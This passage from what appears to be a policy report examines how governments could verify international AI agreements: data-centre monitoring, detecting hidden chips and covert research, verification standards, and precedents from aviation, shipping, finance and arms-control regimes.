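| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
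| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and other sources | Third parties can't easily check it |

If one government supplies the network taps, the other will suspect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. The verifier has to check that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence, and that the evidence agrees with what the operator declared.

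Harack and colleagues propose combining monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with one special data centre that both sides have examined. For the hacking test, the developer would load its encrypted model there, the inspectorate would load its questions, and only the score would come out. This could keep both the weights and the questions secret, which neither a secure room nor a proof from the developer's own machines does. They list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices. The arrangement still depends on each government believing that its engineers would have found any hidden flaw in the chips.

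### How long the equipment would take

Harack and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rated a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as "maybe" after the same period. They expected verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited.

These are expert judgements, and nobody has built the whole system. However, Harack and colleagues chose several assumptions that made their conclusion harder to reach, including that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that the users under inspection would include military and intelligence agencies.

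Mechanisms built into chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years until enough data centres have the new chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. This delay favours sensors and network taps, because operators could fit some versions to the chips they already own.

Two developments in 2026 suggest that the effort has begun. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing frontier development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

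Tools for verifying AI workloads still weren't ready to deploy at the start of December, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, which would make it verifiable but very expensive. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

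Even finished verification equipment might go unused. Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, although the available technology has also set limits.

### Machines that nobody has declared

A sensor is useless in a data centre that inspectors have never heard of. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements through control of hardware, and sorted their measures by three problems:

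- keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities
- finding existing chips outside the system.

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but two have no measures at all for finding hidden facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the problems of declared and new chips to remain manageable even if dangerous training comes to need far less computation. Inspectors monitor every declared chip, so the number needed for a violation matters less, and as a last resort they can have the power cut. New chips come from a very concentrated industry, in which TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and ASML alone makes the lithography machines they require. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on hidden chips, because a smaller facility is harder to find.

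Developers could already hide large training runs from outsiders, because many AI chips are unaccounted for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, they could carry out 40 training runs of 10^26 operations at once, with 25,000 chips for each.

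Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public data, in which software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

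If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then in about six months a training run that takes 25,000 H100s today would fit in the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Some proposals would already require inspectors to find much smaller sites. Four of the eight proposals give thresholds for outright bans, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 13-week run of 10^24 operations needs only about 250 H100s.

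The third premise looks achievable for declared data centres after several years of work. The difficulty with undeclared ones is that inspectors don't know where they are, which has little to do with protecting secrets. Whistleblowers and national intelligence may offer the best chance of finding these sites, since neither relies on a site having a large cooling plant, though a smaller project also has fewer people who might talk.

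### Research that needs few chips

A treaty that limited only computing power would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, so some proposals would restrict research as well. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at declared organisations, five at the use of declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soon. Others, such as software that screens all of a company's code and reports only prohibited research, still need development.

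Research often needs far less hardware than training a frontier model. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Secret data centres are therefore the hardest problem on his list. This problem will get harder if AI models become able to do most of the research, since a covert project would no longer need to recruit scientists.

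Many AI research ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. The largest clusters are the easiest to monitor, and inspectors could examine the training code on them for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop a secret project from inventing a new method, but it would make that method harder to use at scale.

Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would restrict. That is sensible in a catalogue of mechanisms, but inspectors couldn't use many of them until someone decided. An auditor reading a company's code needs a definition of prohibited research to check it against, and so does an employee signing a statement that none is taking place. For instance, a method for cleaning training data might make a model both safer and more capable. Negotiators, not monitoring technology, would have to determine whether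 it was allowed.

### Standards to write before the inspectors arrive

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for an AI counterpart to each. It rates a shared database of public information, such as research papers, company announcements and shipping records, as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states must submit, receives a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

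The IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and what appears in public sources, and Krawec recommends the same kind of cross-checking for AI. This requires records in a common form, but Krawec notes that formal standards for verifying AI development don't exist. A standards body could already define what a hardware inventory should contain, even though nobody can yet compel a company to provide one.

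The case for starting early is strongest for chip identification. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joined the agreement. Until tracking begins, each month's production adds to the stock they would have to search for. Enforcing export controls also gives governments a reason to start without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to enforce American controls by checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. It focuses on methods that could be in place within about a year, and notes that these could also help monitor future international agreements. Accredited outside auditors could carry out some of them.

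The workload logs that Dean and Larsen propose can also record the type of chip, the model and the data. Since companies use different chips, the log format needs an agreed weight for each type of chip before anyone can add up the hours. A government can't recover logs that nobody kept, whereas it can replace a poor safety test and apply the new one to next year's models.

Some enabling standards would be short, such as a procedure for making reference recordings. Kimpson's results suggest that an inspector should be present throughout and that the operator should run every kind of declared work. Standards for enclosures would take longer to develop because somebody has to design and attack the hardware first. Ansari argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that it reliably shows interference, and that it would be wrong to aim for hardware no state could ever break into.

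*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. It suggests requiring several parties to approve the use of any mechanism that can also enforce the rules. A government will suspect that a device designed by its rival alone is a tool for spying or sabotage, so the two may have to develop it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable subjects for joint research. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to continue their talks on AI safety (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

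Drafters might also prepare for a treaty with different terms from the one governments agree to. Chip identifiers and basic logs would be useful under almost any limit on computation, so work on them is the least likely to be wasted. A sensor that distinguishes training from inference would be much less useful if governments allowed both.

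## What came first in aviation, shipping, finance and arms control

Engineers could agree on chip identifiers and log formats years before any government has the power to inspect a data centre. The fourth premise is that such early work makes a later inspection regime more likely or improves it. AI is too new to test this, but older regimes offer some evidence. This section compares when each regime had its first common standard, first binding obligation, first inspection by outsiders, and first consequences for failure.

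### Aviation

In aviation, governments first tried strict rules. The Paris Convention of 1919 had eight technical annexes, on matters such as airworthiness certificates and air traffic rules, with the same legal force as the treaty. An international commission could amend them by a three-quarters vote, so a state could be bound by a rule it had opposed. Ratajczyk (2014) argues in *Regional aviation safety organisations* that these features, combined with the politics of the time, kept important states out, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

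Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards, and each state must either apply them or notify ICAO where its own practice differs. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, the Chicago conference drafted twelve annexes to guide states until the treaty took effect. ICAO was established on 4 April 1947 and adopted its first licensing standards for pilots and other personnel a year later. By 2014 the convention had 191 parties. Ratajczyk thinks the right to opt out of a standard helped to attract them.

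For four decades, no international programme checked whether national regulators applied these standards. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to assess the regulators of countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. (An FAA order names a foreign airline's crash in New York as the trigger, but dates it to 1991.)

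ICAO had been issuing international standards since the 1940s, but most of the countries the FAA first assessed didn't meet them. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that only 6 of the first 15 did. Others lacked inspectors, proficiency checks for pilots, or even aviation regulations. A later GAO report, also titled *Aviation Safety*, put the failures at 16 of 26 countries by September 1993. The FAA hadn't chosen these countries at random, so the world average may have been better.

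The United States could penalise them under an existing treaty, the Chicago Convention, which lets a scheduled airline enter a country only with that country's permission. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the agency used this power. The FAA formally established the programme in August 1992 and began publishing its verdicts in 1994. Under a policy published in October 1995, airlines from a country that failed the assessment could keep their existing services to the United States but not expand them, and those that didn't yet fly there couldn't start.

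ICAO followed with its own inspections. In 1995 some member states complained that it could not ensure that every state met its obligations, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO set up a voluntary programme, carried out 67 assessments within two years, and confirmed that the problem was worldwide. A conference of national aviation directors recommended mandatory audits in 1997, the ICAO Assembly agreed in 1998, and the audits began on 1 January 1999. ICAO's accounts do not mention the American programme, but the timing suggests that it added pressure. If ICAO had done nothing, other countries would have had to accept American judgements of their regulators or make their own.

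Warwick, who covered the 1998 ICAO Assembly for the aviation press, reported that the audits gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. These fell short of full enforcement because ICAO could examine a state but not ground its airlines. Flight International reported that some states refused to recognise ICAO's mandate to audit them, on grounds of sovereignty.

ICAO has relied on publicity instead. During the voluntary stage, only the assessed state saw the results. From 1999 every member received a summary, and later the full report. *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* says that in 2006 the aviation directors agreed to post results on ICAO's public website. Each step made it easier for other governments, and eventually passengers, to react to a bad result.

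The audits haven't produced full compliance. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average of 68.67% effective implementation for audits between 2022 and 2024. Scores were lowest for investigating accidents, at 56.05%, and for resolving known safety problems, at 57.14%. Aquilina (2024), in *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security*, was still asking what ICAO would need to enforce its standards.

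### Shipping

The sinking of the Titanic in 1912 led to the first international convention on safety at sea, in 1914. IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* explains that the First World War kept it from entering into force. Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries still used it for their own regulations, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. Eighteen countries agreed in 1929 on a new version, which took effect in 1933.

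A ship's flag state, the country where its owner had registered it, was mainly responsible for checking it. Some flag states were lax, since strict checks might drive away owners who paid them registration fees. The 1929 convention let officials in foreign ports check a ship's certificates, but ports had no common system for doing so.

In March 1978, as several European maritime authorities were about to start a modest scheme for checking crews' living and working conditions, the tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany, spilling a huge amount of oil. Public anger led governments to broaden the scheme to safety and pollution, according to a history by the Paris MoU, the organisation that resulted. Fourteen countries signed the new memorandum in January 1982, and it took effect that July. Port inspectors now check foreign ships against existing international conventions. According to *The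 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, they can detain a ship, and the authorities can ban one that inspectors have repeatedly detained.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, took longer to start auditing governments. Before that, it asked member states to assess themselves. Slides published by TRACECA, a transport programme for Europe, the Caucasus and Asia, list the problems with this: states could choose whether to submit an assessment, the reports were confidential, and nobody verified them. In 2003 the IMO Assembly endorsed a voluntary audit scheme that would be designed so that it could later become mandatory.

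IMO's *Historic background* reports that auditors examined 67 member states under this scheme between September 2006 and December 2015. Amendments to existing treaties made the audits mandatory on 1 January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. This is the clearest precedent for the fourth premise, because people designed a voluntary scheme with a binding one in mind, tested it for nine years, and made it binding without needing a new disaster to prompt them. But they already had an international organisation, widely accepted treaties and a request from a UN commission for binding measures.

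Shipping also made a process standard compulsory, nine years after it began as advisory guidelines. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people, and the inquiry blamed the company's management as well as the crew. IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* records that guidelines on managing ships safely followed in 1989, then a code in 1993 that became mandatory in July 1998.

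### Money laundering

The leaders of the seven largest Western economies and the European Commission set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, initially to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. FATF never had a treaty. Less than a year later, in April 1990, it published 40 recommendations for national laws and financial systems, according to FATF's *20 years*. A 1988 UN convention obliged its parties to make laundering drug money a crime, but the recommendations were only a political commitment. From the early 1990s, teams of officials from FATF members evaluated one another's countries.

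These peer reviews couldn't cover countries outside the group, and launderers could move their money there, so FATF began to assess non-members too. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, it examined 47 jurisdictions against 25 criteria in 2000 and 2001 and put 23 on a public list of non-cooperative countries and territories. None of the 23 belonged to FATF at the time.

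Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people and 400 offshore banks, was the first to face penalties. In December 2001 FATF announced that its members would apply counter-measures, including closer surveillance of transactions, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Nauru in deep FATF water*. By October 2006 no countries remained on FATF's list.

The pressure also worked on larger countries. Russia and Israel were on the first list, and both changed their laws. However, a country could leave the list by adopting and applying better rules, so the empty list doesn't show how much laundering stopped. The episode still shows that voluntary standards can gain force without a treaty when their sponsors control something others need, in this case access to the main financial centres. Two rivals of similar strength would find it harder to put this kind of pressure on each other.

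### The seismologists who prepared for a test ban

Nuclear testing is the best example of experts developing a verification technique before governments agreed on what it would verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow.

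In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data to detect underground explosions. The group didn't have to decide whether to ban them, so scientists from both sides of the Cold War could work together while their governments were still testing weapons.

The group designed a network of stations, procedures for sharing their data, and centres to analyse it. It ran its first large technical test in 1984, a second in 1991, and a third from 1995. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and its seismic monitoring system drew heavily on the group's designs and experience.

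The group wrote enabling standards, which tell inspectors how to collect and share evidence. It didn't need to know the treaty's final terms because almost any limit on underground testing would require good seismic data. It also had years to find faults in its system before anyone relied on that system to make an accusation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the yield was below a kiloton. But inspectors can't demand access to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Two decades of technical work gave governments a way to detect explosions and may have made the treaty easier to negotiate, but it wasn't enough to get all the required states to ratify.

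### Nuclear safeguards

With nuclear safeguards, the right to inspect came before the detailed rules. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In return, countries receiving help would accept checks that they weren't using it to make weapons. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in July 1957 and gave the agency power to send inspectors to projects it assisted, and to other facilities at a state's request. The agency approved its first technical rules for safeguards in 1961, and these covered only fairly small reactors.

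For nuclear safeguards, a political agreement came first and created the demand for a technical standard. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Negotiators then worked out what this meant in practice, and the IAEA published the resulting model agreement in 1972. Its aim was the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it did not say how much was significant. Experts supplied the figures several years later.

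Under the 1972 model, inspectors concentrated on material that a state had declared, a serious weakness that Iraq exploited. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities during the 1980s, while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site as those facilities. They discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for further agreements. It binds only states that accept it, which must declare more of their activities and give inspectors access to more places.

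The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on others to penalise non-compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The paper also notes that an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections followed, and eventually sanctions.

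### Chemical weapons and the INF Treaty

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed countries to produce and store them, and it provided no inspectors. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s increased the pressure for a stronger treaty. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

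The Chemical Weapons Convention set out the obligation, the technical rules and the inspection rights together. Its annexes sort chemicals into schedules and set the quantities that trigger duties. For example, a country must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a chemical weapon also used to make plastics. Plants that produce more than 200 tonnes a year are open to routine inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, began work as soon as the treaty took effect.

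Negotiators had prepared the package over more than a decade. From 1988, several governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants to test whether the draft rules would work and whether companies could protect their secrets. The convention's history is therefore also evidence for starting technical work early, but its drafters already had a mandate to negotiate a ban.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger powers to inspect than to punish violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and promised to give up its chemical weapons. Investigators later found that it had used them again, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation, including its vote. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW can also carry out challenge inspections, which a state can request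 when it suspects another of breaking the convention. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The INF Treaty took even less time to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev's government dropped its country's traditional resistance to intrusive inspections. The treaty's text and attached protocols defined the banned missiles, listed the sites, and specified what inspectors could do. It took effect on 1 June 1988, and inspections began a month later. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States created an agency that year to train its own inspectors and escort the Soviet ones. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

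Once both leaders wanted the deal, their experts could write the rules quickly, partly because both sides knew exactly which missiles it covered. But the deal depended on that political will, and no neutral body could punish a violation. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia halted inspections under the later New START treaty on long-range weapons in August 2022 and announced the following February that it was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

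### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, has neither a precise standard nor inspectors. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it doesn't specify those quantities. A numerical limit would have been less useful than one for plutonium or phosgene, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a biological agent from a tiny sample.

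The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues write that defectors exposed the programme after the convention's own procedures had failed to detect it. In response, governments had experts examine 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. The experts concluded that some could help, especially in combination. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories.

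In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Its representative argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no verification system.

Supporters of the protocol blame the American government for its failure. Critics blame the difficulty of verifying biology, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. Both explanations are probably partly right. The failure is the strongest counterexample to the view that drafting rules makes a regime more likely, because the negotiators had detailed rules, years of expert work and a proven violation, and still failed to reach an agreement. The seismologists' work continued without a treaty because governments could keep running the stations,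 but most of the protocol consisted of inspection powers that had no use until states agreed to them.

### The sequences side by side

| Regime | First common standard | Binding obligation | Outside inspection | Consequences | What supplied the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil aviation | 1919 in Paris; ICAO's from 1948 | 1947 for ICAO members, who may opt out of a standard | 1991 by the United States; mandatory ICAO audits in 1999 | American limits on airlines from the early 1990s | A crash, then American pressure |
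| Shipping | 1914, never in force; 1929 | 1933 | 1982 in European ports; mandatory IMO audits in 2016 | Detention of ships from 1982 | The Titanic, then an oil spill |
| Money laundering | 1990 | None for the recommendations as such | Peer review from the early 1990s; non-members from 2000 | Blacklist in 2000; counter-measures in 2001 | Drug money and pressure from large economies |
| Nuclear test ban | Data exchange, designed from 1976 and tested from 1984 | Signed in 1996, not in force | Remote monitoring only | None under the treaty | The end of the Cold War |
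| Nuclear safeguards | 1961; model agreement in 1972 | 1957 for assisted projects; 1970 for treaty members | Early 1960s; wider access from 1997 | Reports to the Security Council, first over Iraq in 1991 | Help with nuclear energy, then Iraq |
| Chemical weapons | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | Syria's loss of rights in 2021 | Iraqi attacks and the end of the Cold War |
| INF missiles | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | American withdrawal in 2019 | A change in Soviet policy |
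| Biological weapons | None precise enough to check | 1975 | None | None set by the treaty itself | The Soviet scandal, which didn't suffice |

In aviation and shipping, standards preceded systematic outside inspection by decades. The first American assessments came 43 years after ICAO's first licensing standards, and the European port inspections came 53 years after the 1929 shipping convention. In finance, FATF took only about ten years to go from writing recommendations to judging non-members. In three of the five arms control regimes, the detailed rules came with the political bargain or after it. In the test ban they came before it, and the biological weapons regime never got detailed rules.

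The long gaps in aviation and shipping suggest that standards don't turn into inspections by themselves. An accident usually had to embarrass governments first. Aviation's experience suggests that an unchecked standard may even give false comfort. Ratajczyk explains that if a state hasn't reported a difference from a standard, other states may presume that it complies fully. At the end of 2013, more than 70% of ICAO's members had no working system for finding and reporting such differences, so some governments couldn't reliably have told others where they fell short.

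Still, early standards gave inspectors something to apply when the accidents came. After the crash on Long Island, the FAA didn't have to define a competent regulator, and it could judge other countries by rules they had already accepted. Those countries would probably have resisted more if it had insisted on American rules. The European Union's aviation safety agency later proposed requirements for foreign airlines that went beyond ICAO's, but Ratajczyk reports that it dropped them after operators objected that they didn't respect the Chicago Convention.

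ICAO's 67 voluntary assessments also gave the aviation directors evidence, gathered by a common method from countries that had volunteered. Before then, a government could dismiss complaints about weak regulators as American prejudice. In shipping, voluntary audits gave the IMO almost a decade to revise its audit standard before every member had to be audited against it.

The fourth premise is that early standards make a later regime more likely and better, and these histories support the second half more than the first. Early standards made inspections quicker to organise and harder to dismiss as one country's invention. It is much less clear that they made inspections more likely, because something else usually prompted countries to adopt them in the end, and the INF Treaty introduced inspections without any earlier standard.

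### The standards that never led to inspections

Even this modest conclusion rests on a biased sample, because these regimes are well known largely because most of them ended up with inspectors. ISO has published more than 25,000 standards, and hardly any have led to an international inspectorate with power over governments. Many, such as those for screw threads, never needed one, but some concern serious dangers.

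Nuclear power has had international safety standards for more than 60 years and two very large accidents, but it still has no mandatory international safety inspections. The IAEA has published standards since 1958, and since the early 1980s it has offered to send expert teams to review the safety of power plants. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which countries review one another's reports. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency's director general proposed that its experts review randomly selected plants, but member states agreed only to voluntary reviews.

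The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear material since the early 1960s. Governments gave its inspectors access because they feared that other governments would build bombs. They could leave nuclear safety to national regulators because an unsafe reactor mainly endangers the country that runs it, although Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. The powers that governments give AI inspectors may depend less on the quality of the standards than on whether governments think of dangerous AI more as an accident at home or as a weapon abroad.

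### Auditing a regulator and catching a cheat

ICAO's auditors assess whether a national regulator can do its job. They examine its laws, staff, licences and inspections using a standard set of questions. When they can't find enough evidence of compliance, they record a deficiency, so the state has to show that it complies. A bad result may mean that a poor country can't afford inspectors, and the usual remedy is training and money. The state generally wants its regulator to improve, since its own passengers fly on the planes and its airlines want access to foreign airports.

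Treaty inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a competent government is lying. Iraq kept good records of its declared nuclear material while running a secret enrichment programme. A more capable Iraqi nuclear regulator would have improved those records without revealing the programme, and might even have helped to hide it. An AI audit modelled on ICAO's could miss an army's undeclared model in the same way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI body modelled on ICAO, the IMO and FATF, but leaves out military AI.

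Aviation safety audits can also tolerate more delay than arms control inspections. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO postponed ten audit activities at the request of the states concerned. Such a delay is inconvenient but does little harm, since a weak regulator will probably still be weak in six months. Under the INF Treaty, once inspectors had named a site, the host country had nine hours to get them there.

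## Whether AI standards should be written before there is power to enforce them

In aviation and shipping, early standards improved later inspections but did little to bring them about, and governments took decades to move from standards to inspections. People who want international rules for AI disagree about whether there is time to follow the same sequence. Some would write standards now, while others would start with a treaty, with the technology to verify compliance with one, or with safety measures that each country adopts for its own reasons.

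### Four places to start

The main argument for writing standards first is that standards bodies work slowly, and a government that suddenly wants a rule can't make up for years of missing committee work. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against assuming that standards can wait until researchers have worked out how to make AI safe. They expect good safety methods to reach the law sooner if a respected body already exists to turn them into standards.

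Starting early could save years if there is a treaty, and the work would also be useful without one. A published standard gives outsiders a minimum to judge developers by, gives private auditors something to audit against, and saves new companies from working out good practice themselves. In the United States, standards work has special protection under antitrust law, so rival developers can cooperate on safety with less legal risk.

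Supporters of a halt to AI development think those years are the problem. The website If Anyone Builds It has a draft treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with notes on how to verify it. According to the notes, checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. The second task becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before a treaty takes effect, and it might become impossible. The draft needs hardly any safety standards, because its inspectors mainly have to check what the chips are doing. The treaty's agency would develop better verification methods.

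Governments would probably be less willing to accept a halt to development than any other rule, though it is the easiest to define. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, instead propose a conditional treaty. Development could continue unless national AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case governments would have to ensure that it paused. The institutes would choose a compute threshold and decide how to count compute towards it. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. The United States and China would both have to join, and the treaty would ideally cover military models.

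This proposal settles who decides and leaves the standards for later. The UN climate convention began similarly, with broad obligations that later agreements made more specific. This approach lets governments commit themselves while they are willing. But the institutes would then have to decide what counts as unacceptable using existing tests. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set compute thresholds that differ by up to a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and Britain's institute has said that tests can't currently certify a model as safe. If the American institute considered a Chinese model too dangerous and its Chinese counterpart disagreed, the treaty would provide no way to resolve the disagreement. The American testers might not even have examined the model, since institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their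 own countries.

A third group would start with equipment, on the grounds that governments won't sign an agreement they can't check. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such equipment and therefore has an interest in the answer, gives three examples of claims it could help prove:

- certain chips are only running existing models
- the model on those chips is the one that passed agreed tests
- a training run is following agreed code and data.

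Nuclear testing is a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The limit was precise, but the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion, and the treaty didn't take effect until 1990. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment that Amodo cites, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

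The American and Soviet scientists knew which number they had to measure, but Amodo doesn't yet know what an AI agreement will limit. Some of its tools would work for several kinds of rule and others for only one, so it has asked companies and governments which claims matter most. Even a modest draft standard would help answer that question.

The last option requires no agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) says that binding, enforceable commitments are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan suggests that each government reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and that the two share ways of testing for dangerous abilities. In Sheehan's example, a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary.

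In the Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend regular exchanges between technical experts, without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. Even these exchanges need careful planning. When the two countries met in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

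Parallel action suits dangers that each government fears for its own reasons, such as a terrorist who gets help from an AI model. It works less well against a race, in which each side will hold back only if it knows the other is doing so. Sheehan thinks talks can show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, but he acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee action and that the whole approach may not be enough.

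### Europe passed the law first

The European Union committed to binding rules for high-risk AI before the supporting standards existed. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of these requirements to when the standards become available.

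The amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The first of the new standards, on quality management, took effect ten weeks after the original date for the hiring and policing duties.

Late standards were one of several reasons lawmakers postponed duties under the EU AI Act. Some member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce it, the Commission's own guidance was behind schedule, and companies lobbied for more time. But the missing standards gave all of them a reasonable argument for delay, since a company can hardly prepare for requirements whose details nobody has written. Lawmakers chose to postpone the duties rather than rely on the Act's fallback, which lets the Commission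 write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't deliver.

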